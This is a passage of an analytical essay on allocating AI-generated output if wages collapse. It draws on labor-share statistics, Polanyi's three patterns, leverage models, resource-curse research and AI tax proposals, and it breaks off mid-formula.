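# How to allocate AI-generated output if wages collapse: judging the institutions that could do it

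## What wages do now, and the three ways societies allocate output

Allocation determines who receives the goods and services a society produces. In rich countries today, most of it happens through wages, which workers spend on groceries, rent and dentist's bills for themselves and often for a few others. Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask what could replace wages if machines did most of the work, so that output kept growing while employers had less and less reason to pay anyone. Proposals include cash for every citizen, free public services, and a personal stake in the firms and machines that produce the output. None of these is wholly new. People have lived, and some still live, on shared game, temple rations, oil money and rents, and anthropologists and historians have recorded how well these arrangements worked for them.

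### What a wage does besides paying for work

A wage is primarily a price that an employer offers to get a job done and raises when nobody applies. If machines did the work, wages would no longer be needed for this purpose, but something would still have to serve their other purposes.

Wages spread purchasing power. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022), a Brookings Institution working paper, starts from the fact that work is the main source of income for people of working age. Millions of employers pay wages separately, so no office keeps a list of everyone to be paid, no legislature has to renew that list each year, and a firm that fails stops only its own payroll. Children, the old and the sick mostly depend on wages indirectly, through a relative who earns or through taxes and contributions taken from pay.

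Wages also determine who has a claim to output. Nearly everyone accepts "I worked for it" as a justification, which spares a society most of the argument over what each person deserves. Other claims depend on work too: public pensions often require a record of contributions, unemployment benefit goes to people who have had a job, and many Americans get their health insurance from an employer. A society that lost its wages would therefore also lose many of its rules for who gets welfare benefits. Korinek and Juelfs want governments to rewrite those rules early, so that benefits no longer depend on working, and to move taxes off labor and onto things like land.

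Workers also have leverage because they can withhold their labor. Nurses can strike and a programmer can quit, so employers have a self-interested reason to keep paying them. Someone who lives on a monthly payment from a fund has much less leverage.

Besides money, work gives people structure, company and a sense of purpose. Korinek and Juelfs call these work amenities, and point out that anyone who values them could keep working for their sake while living on other income. They matter a good deal to how people would live after wages collapsed, but they have little bearing on how output is allocated.

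### The figures for 2026, and what "collapse" means

Employee compensation (wages plus benefits) was 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data reported in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country. In theory it equals gross domestic product, now about $33 trillion a year, so employees were receiving over $16 trillion a year.

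If the last quarter looks similar, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of gross domestic income. Their share was 49.5% in 1929, the first year in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' annual series *Shares of gross domestic income*, so some accounts are wrong to call 2026 the first such year on record. The share climbed, with dips, to a peak of 58.4% in 1970. It was 56.6% in 2000 and, in the Bureau's September 2026 revision, 50.9% in 2025. One percentage point is now worth about $330 billion a year, so the current gap from the 1970 peak is nearly $3 trillion a year.

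Labor's share of income can fall without pay falling, as International Business Times also notes. Other incomes, especially profits, have grown faster. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4%, and corporate profits rose by $206 billion, after rising by $384 billion the quarter before.

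A second official measure shows a similar decline at a higher level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* covers businesses outside farming. Its figure is higher than the first measure partly because it includes an estimate for the labor of the self-employed. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), this measure held between roughly 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. Neither measure cleanly separates workers' income from owners' income. What remains of gross domestic income after employee compensation includes the earnings of a self-employed plumber, taxes on production, and the wear and tear of machines, as well as profits, interest and rent. "Labor share" and "capital share" are therefore useful but rough labels for the two parts.

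AI has probably not caused much of the decline yet. The compensation share had already fallen from 56.6% in 2000 to 52.2% in 2014, when AI was doing very little of anyone's work. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but he pointed to signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors, Reuters reported. At the average pace of decline from 2000 to 2025, the compensation share would take more than two centuries to reach zero. At the faster pace since 2020, it would take about sixty years, though a jump in the share that year, during the pandemic, exaggerates the later decline. Anyone who expects wages to collapse soon therefore needs an argument about why technology would break the trend.

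Here, "collapse" means that the labor share falls toward zero while output grows. The labor share is *wℓ*/*Y*, where *w* is the average wage, *ℓ* is the amount of work people do and *Y* is output. Total pay is the labor share times output, so what happens to pay when the share collapses depends on how much output grows. Suppose output grows tenfold. If the labor share falls from 50% to 5%, workers as a group earn the same as before, which would be a scandal in an economy that much richer. If it falls to 1%, their total pay drops by four fifths, which would be catastrophic, at least for people with nothing else to live on.

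### Whether wages will collapse

Korinek and Juelfs argue that wages could collapse. They observe that technological progress has been roughly neutral since the Industrial Revolution, meaning that wages and output grew at about the same rate, but it doesn't have to be. Progress can be biased against labor, so that pay still grows but more slowly than output, and they cite research that found this pattern in most countries in recent decades. It can also save labor in absolute terms, so that firms want less labor at any given wage and total pay shrinks while output rises. They argue that something like this has already happened to Americans with less education. Real wages stagnated or fell for large groups, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributed most of the decline to automation.

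The next stage is perfect substitution. Let *F*(*ℓ*, *m*) be what an economy can produce with *ℓ* units of work and *m* machines. Machines are perfect substitutes for labor if, for every *ℓ* above zero and every *m*, there is some additional number of machines Δ*m* such that

*F*(0, *m* + Δ*m*) ≥ *F*(*ℓ*, *m*).

Enough machines working alone can make anything that people and machines can make together, so labor stops being essential. In every earlier wave of mechanization it stayed essential, since even a better loom was useless without someone to run it. This is one of the main reasons progress raised wages.

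The cost of having a machine do a job limits what an employer will pay a person to do it. A machine that could replace a bookkeeper at a cost of $500 an hour would threaten no bookkeeper, but if that cost falls to $8, so does the most that a human bookkeeper can ask. For centuries, workers facing such falling limits have moved into work that machines did badly and that therefore paid better. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, no such work remains. Korinek and Juelfs call labor economically redundant once the machines that replace it cost less than human subsistence, the point at which a person could no longer stay alive on a market wage.

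Economists often answer with comparative advantage, the principle that a country worse at making everything still gains from trade, because its partner does better to concentrate on what it makes best. By the same logic, people should always find something to sell to an economy of machines, though what they earn could be less than the cost of food. Korinek and Juelfs quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared human workers to farm horses in the age of the tractor. Horses kept whatever comparative advantage they had, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

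The paper cites forecasts of human-level AI that range from 2029 (the futurist Ray Kurzweil) to a 50% chance by the early 2060s (a broad survey of AI researchers). Its account of what AI can do dates from 2022, with GPT-3 as a leading example. The argument does not depend on either the forecasts or that account, because it concerns what follows if machines become good enough and cheap enough, regardless of when.

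One of three replies that deserve weight is that customers will go on wanting some things from a person. Korinek and Juelfs call the resulting work nostalgic jobs, in which employers hire people merely for being human, although a machine would be cheaper and better. Priests, cellists and football players might be examples. If machines made everything else, the labor share would be roughly the fraction of all spending that went to human-made services (a little less, since a restaurant with human waiters also pays for its ovens). That fraction might well grow as other things became cheap. A society that spent a fifth of its income this way would have a labor share of nearly a fifth, which is far below today's but not a collapse. Nobody knows how big the fraction would be among people who had grown up with machine tutors and machine nurses. It would also depend on who could afford these services.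 If most income went to the owners of machines, the number of jobs would depend on which human services those owners wanted.

Another reply is that some tasks will stay human because machines cannot do them or are not allowed to. If even one indispensable step in production needs a person, the condition for perfect substitution fails, and people who can do that step may become very well paid because everything that goes with it has become plentiful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with easily checked answers and what it achieves on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is only weak support for the idea of a permanent human task, because the tests cover the systems of 2026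 and the researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. A legislature could make a task permanently human by requiring human judges or a doctor's signature, but the wage would then exist because of that political decision, and the job would be a way of allocating income.

In the last reply, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to pass clinical trials that take years, and patients won't benefit much until someone reforms the trials. Kapoor and one of his two coauthors, Arvind Narayanan, made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They held that the use of AI in safety-critical fields trails its invention by decades.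 They call AI "normal" in the same sense that electricity and the internet are normal.

This is a good argument against a collapse in the next few years, but it is weak evidence about where wages end up, because a slow transition can finish in the same place as a fast one. Electricity took decades to spread, and it still reached almost everywhere. A slow transition would also leave more time to build institutions that might replace wages, which matters a lot if they are slow to build. The disagreement therefore depends on whether there is any essential work that machines will never do for less than it costs a person to live, and on how much of their income people would spend on the company and skill of other people. No one can measure either today. What follows assumes that wages collapse and asks which institutions could then decide who gets what.

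### Polanyi's three patterns

Korinek and Juelfs remark that machines able to make labor redundant would also produce so much that it should "in principle be easy" to distribute more. But distributing that output year after year requires a standing arrangement, and there are a limited number of kinds.

The usual terms for telling them apart go back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he wanted to show that an economy run by market prices alone was recent and unusual. In most societies, he argued, people produced and shared goods as relatives, neighbors or subjects, and cared more about their standing than their possessions. He traced the order in these economies to a few patterns, and in a later essay, "The Economy as Instituted Process" (1957), he presented three of them as a general scheme: reciprocity, redistribution and exchange. His most useful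 idea for anyone designing an institution is that each pattern works only where society already has a structure to support it, and goodwill can't replace that structure.

Reciprocity is the movement of goods between people or groups bound by kinship, friendship or alliance, with no central collector. Two families who take turns driving each other's children to school are practicing it. It requires symmetry, meaning that the parties come in matching pairs or sets, so everyone knows who owes whom. Polanyi describes coastal villages on the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, that were each paired with an inland village. The two sent each other fish and breadfruit as gifts, at different times and without written records. A man there also supplied food to his sister's household, while his own wife and children relied on his wife's relatives. In the Kula, an exchange that linked islands over hundreds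 of miles, lifelong partners passed armbands one way around a ring of islands and necklaces the other. An object might take ten years to come round, and no one kept accounts. Polanyi thought reciprocity on this scale would have been impracticable without such pairing.

Redistribution means that a recognized center collects goods or money and distributes them again, a structure called centricity. A town does this when it taxes its residents and sends a fire engine to whichever house is burning. Polanyi used the Bergdama of southern Africa to distinguish redistribution from reciprocity. When a hunter shared his catch with the people who happened to live with him and later received food in return, that was reciprocity. When a headman received the food first, stored it and handed it out, it became redistribution. Having somebody in the middle changes a great deal. Polanyi wrote that those who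 do the redistributing will often try to increase their political power by the way they do it. He gave the example of Kwakiutl chiefs on the Pacific coast of Canada, who distributed wealth at great feasts partly to put their guests in debt to them. The storehouses of ancient Egypt also redistributed goods, with scribes and sharply unequal rations.

In market exchange, people buy and sell goods at prices, and what a person gets depends on what they own or can sell. It operates through a system of price-making markets, in which prices shift with supply and demand. Two people who swap a knife for a goat do not have such a system, and neither does a port where the king has fixed the rate for centuries. Wages are part of market exchange because workers sell their hours at a price and spend the money on goods at other prices. For most people, those hours are the only thing of much value they have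 to sell, so a collapse in wages would matter far more than a collapse in any other price. Markets could still carry on, but they would serve the people who still had something to offer, namely the owners of machines, land and ideas.

Polanyi's 1944 book has a fourth principle, householding, which is production for the use of one's own group, as when a farm family eats what it grows. By 1957 he had dropped it from the list and treated the household or manor as a small case of redistribution, with the head of the family as the center. That is reasonable, but it obscures the fact that a household that can feed itself doesn't depend on payment from anyone else. Few people in a modern city could live this way, but proposals to give people productive assets of their own revive the idea in a new form.

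### Corrections to Polanyi

Polanyi wrote in his 1957 essay that the patterns imply no sequence in time. In the 1960s some anthropologists still treated them more or less as historical stages, with bands of hunters sharing, chiefs and pharaohs redistributing, and modern people trading. Elman Service, for one, made redistribution the mark of the chiefdom, a stage on the way to the state. But Polanyi had already noted that redistribution was gaining ground in the industrial states of his own day, with the Soviet Union as the extreme case. So nobody can dismiss an arrangement as primitive just because hunters used it, or assume that markets will prevail just because they are the latest.

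Societies mix these patterns. The Trobrianders, one of Polanyi's main examples, gave gifts to their in-laws and delivered a large part of their produce to a chief. They also haggled over ordinary goods during Kula voyages, according to Bronisław Malinowski, the anthropologist whose fieldwork Polanyi relied on, and had a separate word for this barter, *gimwali*. An American family today might live on a salary from the market, a grandmother's pension from the state, and the grandmother's free childcare. When wages shrink, the two non-market patterns will already exist, but they will have to provide far more than they do now, and the question is whether they can work at that scale.

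The most serious complaint is that Polanyi played down markets in the ancient world. He wrote that before modern times their role "was no more than incidental to economic life", and he presented Babylonia under King Hammurabi as a bureaucratic storehouse economy. But in the century or so before Hammurabi, merchants from the city of Assur ran a trading colony at Kanesh, in what is now Turkey, and thousands of letters and contracts found there on clay tablets record prices, loans and profits. Morris Silver assembled evidence of this kind against Polanyi in 1983. Peter Temin later studied the prices of barley, dates and other goods that Babylonian astronomers noted down in the last centuries BC, and found that they fluctuated from month to month as market prices do. Those records are more than a thousand years younger than Hammurabi, so they count against Polanyi's general claim more than against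 his description of Hammurabi's Babylonia. Historians have also strongly criticised his account of Speenhamland, the English system of topping up poor people's wages.

Polanyi also wrote that a tribal community keeps all its members from starving unless catastrophe strikes everyone at once, but he based his general picture of tribal society largely on Western Melanesia. The claim may be true of the Trobriand Islands, but it needs checking case by case for other tribal societies.

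The classification still holds, because it sorts ways of moving goods and does not depend on when markets began. But it is harder to draw conclusions from the ancient cases. If Babylonia had traders and prices all along, its storehouses do not prove that a center can supply a whole population by itself, since some of the people who drew rations probably bought the rest of their food.

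## How to test an arrangement when recipients do no paid work

People who do no paid work can't go on strike if they stop receiving the dividend, rations or free medical care they depend on, so anyone judging the arrangement has to work out in advance what would keep it going.

Three tests cover most of what can go wrong with an arrangement. The first is stability, or whether it keeps paying through bad years and changes of ruler or technology. The second is accountability, or whether recipients can see what happens to the pool and can correct or remove the people who run it. The third is capture, or whether those people or some other narrow group can turn the pool or its rules to their own benefit.

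### Questions and warning signs

A good first test of stability is whether payments continue if nobody acts. If a legislature deadlocks and passes no budget, a payment set by a formula in law still goes out, but one that a minister must set each year does not, so an opponent can stop it just by delaying. An assessor would also want to know who can change the formula, how far the payment fell in its worst year, and whether the scheme has outlasted the government that founded it. Warning signs usually appear before the payments stop: officials begin setting the yearly amount at their discretion, the government renews a "temporary" suspension of the formula, or the fund starts to pay out more than it earns.

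The easiest way to check accountability is to ask whether an ordinary recipient with no friends in government could find out what came in last year and where it went, and whether anything would happen if she found something wrong. Some premodern states did reasonably well on this test. Blanton and Fargher (2009), in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, describe how Athenian magistrates of the fourth century BC had to pass a detailed financial audit when they left office. The Ming emperors of China ran a second bureaucracy, the Censorate, which monitored the first and collected commoners' complaints about it. Among the Lozi of the upper Zambezi, one member of the royal council was always a commoner, whose duties included rebuking the king, though only in private. Early signs of failure are that managers stop publishing accounts or publish them two years late, and that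 auditors owe their jobs to the people they audit.

Capture is harder to spot, because insiders can divert a pool without breaking any rule. An assessor can ask who gets more than an equal share, what the managers and their contractors cost, and who picks the board. The economist James Buchanan hoped that uniform rules would remove much of the temptation. He favored a "demogrant", an equal payment to everyone funded by a flat tax. *Welfare without rent seeking?* traces his reasoning that interest groups have little to lobby for when taxes and benefits apply to all alike. This is persuasive for the payments, because if everyone gets $1,000, no lobby can win $1,100 for its members without publicly breaking the rule. But uniform rules don't protect a fund's investments, where a manager can still overpay for a cousin's failing company. Special categories of recipient, loans to insiders and a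 board that the managers choose are all reasons to worry.

An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. If a royal family pays its subjects modest pensions for sixty years and keeps the rest of the oil money, the arrangement is stable but captured by the family.

Formulas, audits and equal shares bind the people who control the pool only if those people lose something by breaking them. So all three tests depend on leverage, meaning what recipients can withhold or do to make those people worse off if they stop the recipients' share.

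### Why the powerful have needed other people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how AI could erode this leverage without anyone seizing power. In their account, people keep governments and markets working for them both explicitly, through actions such as voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because economies and states can't run without human labor and thought. They suspect the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

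The argument about the state is roughly that governments depend on their citizens for taxes and labor. Most taxes come from what citizens earn and produce, so a government gains when they are healthy and can read. Soldiers and police come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. Clerks and judges use their own judgment in applying the law, so they can soften it or delay it. If AI did these jobs, taxes would come from the profits of AI systems, as they come from oil in some countries today. Governments could put down unrest using surveillance and autonomous weapons, with few soldiers who might refuse to fire on their relatives. Elections may continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the people who vote in them.

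Nobody has to intend this. A ministry automates to save money, and an army automates because its rival has. Firms that profit from the change can spend some of that money on politics, which makes it harder for governments to correct the economy.

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by examining the incentives of states and large companies. They argue that the powerful care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labor removes the financial reason and weakens the political one. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. They expect the AI version to be worse, since an oil-rich country has some reason to educate its people in case the oil runs out.

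They add that parents may still want human teachers, but that a government has less reason to fund schools once it no longer profits from an educated workforce.

Changes like this have happened before. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare in which scarce bronze gave power to a small elite in chariots, until cheap iron made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry. Power then spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. If ordinary soldiers gained standing because they were useful, they could lose it once they are no longer needed.

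However, being needed has never been enough to give people leverage. They must also be able to withhold what somebody else needs. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers, but they used the law and the whip to stop them from withholding their labor, and gave them as little as possible.

Drago and Laine suggest a useful measure, the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. For comparison, all corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. As the AI share approaches oil's share in those countries, a government becomes less dependent on its people. Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world, so the measure shows a country's exposure to this risk but can't predict how well it will be governed.

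Both arguments rest on incentives and historical analogies, since no country has yet gone through the change they describe. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while some essential jobs still needed people, those workers would keep a great deal of leverage, though it's less clear how much they would use it for everyone else. Drago and Laine also predict that competition will punish generous states, because a country that taxes its AI companies to support its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't. In the past, competition often rewarded generous states instead. In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2017) model a contest between rulers and citizens, and the most capable states are those where neither side wins outright. But AI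 might take away the leverage citizens need to compete.

### Pensioners, the poor and foreigners

Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI think this view may be too fatalistic. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), they point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labor earns little, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They explain these transfers as the result of a standoff among taxpayers. A rich person who cheats on their taxes faces a legal system funded by the other taxpayers, who keep funding it because anyone who stopped would face the same treatment. In principle, this could continue forever without the recipients contributing anything.

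Pensions and disability benefits already support people who do no paid work, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks such transfers are impossible. But these recipients have more leverage than their earnings suggest. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and nearly every worker hopes to become one. A disabled man may have a sister who works, pays taxes and votes, and who would have to support him herself if the state didn't.

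One test of the reply is to look at people who have less of this kind of backing. In the United States, Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975. But the main federal grant for cash aid to poor families has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year since 1996, and inflation has cut its value roughly in half. Foreigners are a harsher test, because they have no vote in the country that pays and usually no relatives there. In 2024 the main donor governments gave 0.33% of their national income as foreign aid, some of it for strategic reasons. In these examples, groups with less leverage get less support, but they still get some. The comparisons don't prove that leverage explains the difference, because voters may feel that pensioners have earned their money and that compatriots come first.

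The destitute are a small minority today, but if wages collapsed, most voters would depend on transfers. These recipients would have far fewer working relatives to speak for them, though in a functioning democracy they could outvote everyone else.

The essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives some weight to voters' power. Power over AI might be spread among so many companies and institutions that no group of them could overthrow the government. The ordinary rules of democracy would then still apply, and voters who reject wealth taxes today might feel differently about a permanent class of idle plutocrats. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people might still vote while the real decisions were made elsewhere. The disagreement is about whether votes still influence decisions when voters have nothing else to withhold. This is untested,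 because nobody has yet seen a democracy in which hardly anyone works.

### How large a transfer leverage can sustain

A little arithmetic helps to show what is at stake. Suppose a single controller, either a government or a group of owners, decides whether to keep paying. Let *T* be the yearly cost of the transfer, *p* the probability that stopping it provokes a response, and *L* what the response would cost the controller, with *T* and *L* measured as shares of a year's output. A controller who cares about nothing else keeps paying while

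*T* < *p* × *L*.

The probabilities and output losses in this example are invented. Recipients who are also the workforce can strike if their transfers are cut. If a strike has a probability of 0.8 and would reduce output by 30%, the expected loss is 24% of output. The threat could therefore sustain transfers of up to 24% of output, or about $23,000 per person a year in today's US economy. People without jobs can still block roads and storm buildings, but if that unrest has a probability of 0.3 and would reduce output by 10%, it could sustain transfers of only 3%, or about $2,900 per person.

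That comparison overstates the leverage of unrest because it assumes that the cost recurs every year. Strikers can stay out until the money returns, but riots usually die down. If the unrest costs 10% of output once, and the controller then keeps the savings for ten years, the same threat can sustain payments of only 0.3% of output a year, or $290 each.

In an economy ten times as large, 3% of output would come to about $29,000 per person at today's population. Even weak leverage over an economy that rich could support a decent life. But the technology that makes the economy rich may also weaken the threat of unrest. If surveillance cut the probability of unrest to 0.05, and automated firms lost only 2% of output to it, the sustainable transfer would be 0.1% of output, or less than $1,000 each in the larger economy. Transfers made out of goodwill, at the same share of output as today's foreign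 aid, would provide more, roughly $3,200 each.

Courts can change the result dramatically. Let *q* be the probability that a court orders the controller to pay after all and the controller obeys. Stopping then saves only (1 − *q*) × *T* on average, so the transfer survives while

*T* < *p* × *L* / (1 − *q*).

If unrest alone sustains the original 3% transfer, adding a court that succeeds half the time doubles the sustainable transfer to 6%. A court that succeeds nine times in ten raises it to 30%, which is more than the strike could sustain. But the court's probability of success, *q*, includes the chance that the controller obeys its ruling, and the court has no army to enforce it.

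If recipients can vote, a government that stops the payments also risks losing office. If the probability of that is 0.7, and holding office is worth as much to the government as 10% of output, votes add 7% of output to the 3% from unrest. Votes add much less if real control has moved to people who don't stand for election.

When people own assets in their own names, they receive the income unless somebody takes the assets away, and a seizure would alarm other owners. If that alarm were certain to make the controller lose another 10% of output, ownership would add ten points. It would add less if the law put citizens' shares in a special class that a government could cancel without alarming rich owners. Trammell and Ho, who rank schemes by how much control over capital they give people, even imagine machines that citizens could switch off, which would restore something like the power to strike.

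These safeguards shouldn't simply be added together, because some depend on others. Property depends on courts, courts depend on officials who enforce their rulings, and elections depend on both courts and officials. A controller who no longer needed human police might be able to weaken all of them at once. The inequality also leaves out habit and conscience, which can keep a payment going long after the controller has stopped fearing the consequences of ending it.

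### The evidence from taxes and oil

If leverage matters, rulers who depended on taxes should have treated their people better than rulers with their own income. Blanton and Fargher tested this on 30 premodern states, from Athens to the Inca Empire. They distinguished internal revenue, which came from taxes on the broad population, from external revenue, which came from sources the ruler controlled more directly, such as royal estates, trade monopolies, conquered lands or palace slaves. They scored each state on public goods, such as roads, water, safety and food distribution, and on how much control others had over the ruler.

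Rulers who depended on taxpayers nearly always provided public goods such as roads and water, but much less often gave taxpayers a say. The 16 states with internal or mixed revenue averaged 20.1 on public goods and the 14 with external revenue averaged 13.2, with little overlap between the groups. The correlation was 0.79, so revenue source statistically accounts for a little over 60% of the variation. The relationship with control over the ruler was weaker. The averages were 11.4 and 8.7, and the correlation was 0.44, or about a fifth of the variation. Of the 14 externally funded states, 12 scored below 10 on control, but so did half of the other 16.

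Some societies are exceptions. New Kingdom Egypt relied on external revenue and still scored 20 on public goods, even though few people could restrain its ruler. The Swahili town of Lamu restrained its rulers unusually well but provided almost no public goods. Tibet taxed its own people and tied for the lowest score on control. Generous provision is therefore poor evidence of accountability, so an assessor has to check the two separately.

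Thirty cases is a small sample, and the same two researchers judged both revenue and government. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a ruler whom nobody can restrain can more easily seize the mines. A newer study used different measures and found much the same pattern. In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) examined 40 cases from 31 societies, using buildings as part of the evidence. For example, a large palace beside the main square counted toward autocracy, and a council house counted against it. How rulers financed their power was the strongest indicator of how autocratic they were. This supports the earlier finding, but it is also a correlation, and Feinman has long worked with Blanton and Fargher.

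Oil money is the nearest thing modern states have to income without workers. Using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. He found some evidence that such governments use low taxes and patronage to buy off demands for democracy, and that they spend more on repression. Smith and Waldner report in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that his article has almost 4,000 citations, but they are skeptical and discuss counterexamples such as Venezuela, Indonesia and Mexico.

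Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in 2011. They argued that comparing oil states with other states confuses the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between them. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already undemocratic before it found oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, many of them from before they depended on oil or minerals, and found no general tendency for resource income to make them less democratic. If anything, it made them slightly more democratic. In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harm to democracy appears only from about 1980, after many governments had nationalized their oil industries and begun to keep most of the money.

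The dispute is still open, so we can't conclude that money without workers always produces tyranny, but a conditional claim has better support. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) offers a model that explains this difference, in which leaders who were unrestrained before a windfall have little incentive to accept restraints once they no longer need their citizens' money. For AI, this is a reason to set up the courts, audits and ownership rights while governments still depend on wages for much of their revenue.

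Autocrats with oil sometimes pay generously. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that they do so when an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government, as in Oman, and otherwise tend to keep the money, as in Equatorial Guinea. They compared oil states that faced such movements with estimates of how those states would have developed without them. Secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after the threat began, but the results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements did not have this effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil. Eibl and Hertog also expect brief protests to achieve little, which is consistent with the arithmetic about short-lived riots.

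Drago and Laine doubt that anyone should rely on a regime that pays because it fears revolt. It can go back to repression, and AI would make revolts easier to detect and defeat. Eibl and Hertog think welfare tends to last once it exists, because cutting it gives opponents a cause to unite around. The 15-year results suggest that they are right about the past. But those rulers still needed human police to control the opposition, so we can't infer from the results what a government with automated police would do.

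### When a past case is a fair guide

Many arrangements have fed people well for generations. Four questions help decide how much we can learn from each one.

The cases that deserve the most attention are those in which the giver needed little from the recipients and provided for them anyway. A chief who feeds his followers because they fight for him gets a service in return, much as an employer does. His example is good evidence about how to store and divide food, but very weak evidence about whether he would have fed people he had no use for. Failures are informative too. If managers looted a pool even though they needed the people who depended on it, the same design is unlikely to do better when managers don't need those people.

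One test is whether recipients could leave, but leaving gives them leverage only if the state needs them. A taxpayer who emigrates takes revenue with her, while someone who lives on a dividend saves the treasury money by going, so the state could even welcome her departure. Historically, rulers who needed people often had to compete for them. *Collective action, premodern good government* (2024), a later article on the same 30 states, reports that the more autocratic ones tended to lose people to migration and often spent heavily on keeping them in or bringing them back. Yet when Blanton and Fargher coded the threat of exit directly, they got mixed results that they found hard to interpret.

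One test of a case is whether recipients could see the stocks being shared out. In a camp where a hunter brings home an antelope, everybody knows how much meat there is. A villager can look into a granary, or at least knows someone who has carried sacks into it. The assets of a modern fund are entries in a database, and their value may depend on contracts that few recipients could follow. A case in which people kept managers honest by inspecting the stocks themselves therefore applies to a modern fund only if published accounts and independent audits can replace that inspection, and if recipients have some reason to believe the auditors.

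It also matters how many people an arrangement covered. *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* describes how members of small groups keep track of who contributes, and use anger, gossip and ostracism against those who don't. This becomes difficult in larger groups, and a country of 300 million can't rely on gossip to keep its fund managers in line. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* discusses Christopher Boehm's work, which suggests that even in small bands of foragers, equality depends on people joining forces against anyone who tries to dominate.

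An arrangement can still work in a large population. Feinman reports in Scientific American that population explains only around a quarter of the variation in how autocratic the societies in his study were. Among the 30 premodern states, those with larger populations tended to be better governed, and Ming China, with more than 100 million people, was among the best governed. It relied on salaried officials, land surveys and the Censorate. A small case can therefore be a useful guide for a large country, but anyone who relies on it has to say which institution would replace the monitoring that neighbors did.

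## Where to collect the income, and how much there would be

An arrangement that shares money fairly can still fail if the source of that money disappears. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, reports that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. If wages collapsed under current tax law, Congress could be unable to fund existing benefits even as the country grew richer.

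Higher tax rates on wages wouldn't help for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that such a tax can raise. If *s* is the labor share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut back their work when the tax rises, the maximum, as a share of output, is

*s* / (1 + *εs*).

With *ε* at 0.5, a labor share of 50% could yield up to 40% of output, but one of 5% could yield just under 5%, whatever the rate.

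Ramzanali's 34 alternatives range from water fees for data centers to a wealth tax. Most fall on people's spending, machines, the software that runs on them, or the owners of the companies. To choose among them, a government needs to know who would earn the income once machines did the work.

### Why hardware could earn nearly everything

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, divide production into two ingredients. One is physical capital, *K*, which includes chips and robots as well as trucks and factories. The other is the thinking that directs all this equipment, which people (*H*) and AI software (*AI*) supply between them:

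*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)).

Equipment and thinking are complements, like trucks and drivers, so having a lot of one is little use without the other. The scenarios differ only in *G*, which describes how human work and AI combine.

If AI remains a tool that can't do anything without a person, software becomes plentiful while human work stays scarce. The share of income that goes to software rises for a while and then shrinks toward zero. Capital and human work divide the rest, much as they do now. If AI takes over some essential tasks completely, people move into the well-paid tasks that remain. Output grows much more than it would if AI remained a tool, and inequality may stay high for longer, but income is eventually divided the same way.

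Under full automation, the human share goes to zero. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the difference goes to the owners of physical capital, whose share tends to 100%, rather than to software companies. Anyone with a good AI model can copy it onto every available chip almost at once, but somebody has to build each chip and robot. Hardware therefore becomes the bottleneck, and its owners can charge more for it.

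A simple case of their formula shows how quickly this can happen. Let *S* be the total amount of thinking and suppose that

1/*Y* = 0.5/*K* + 0.5/*S*.

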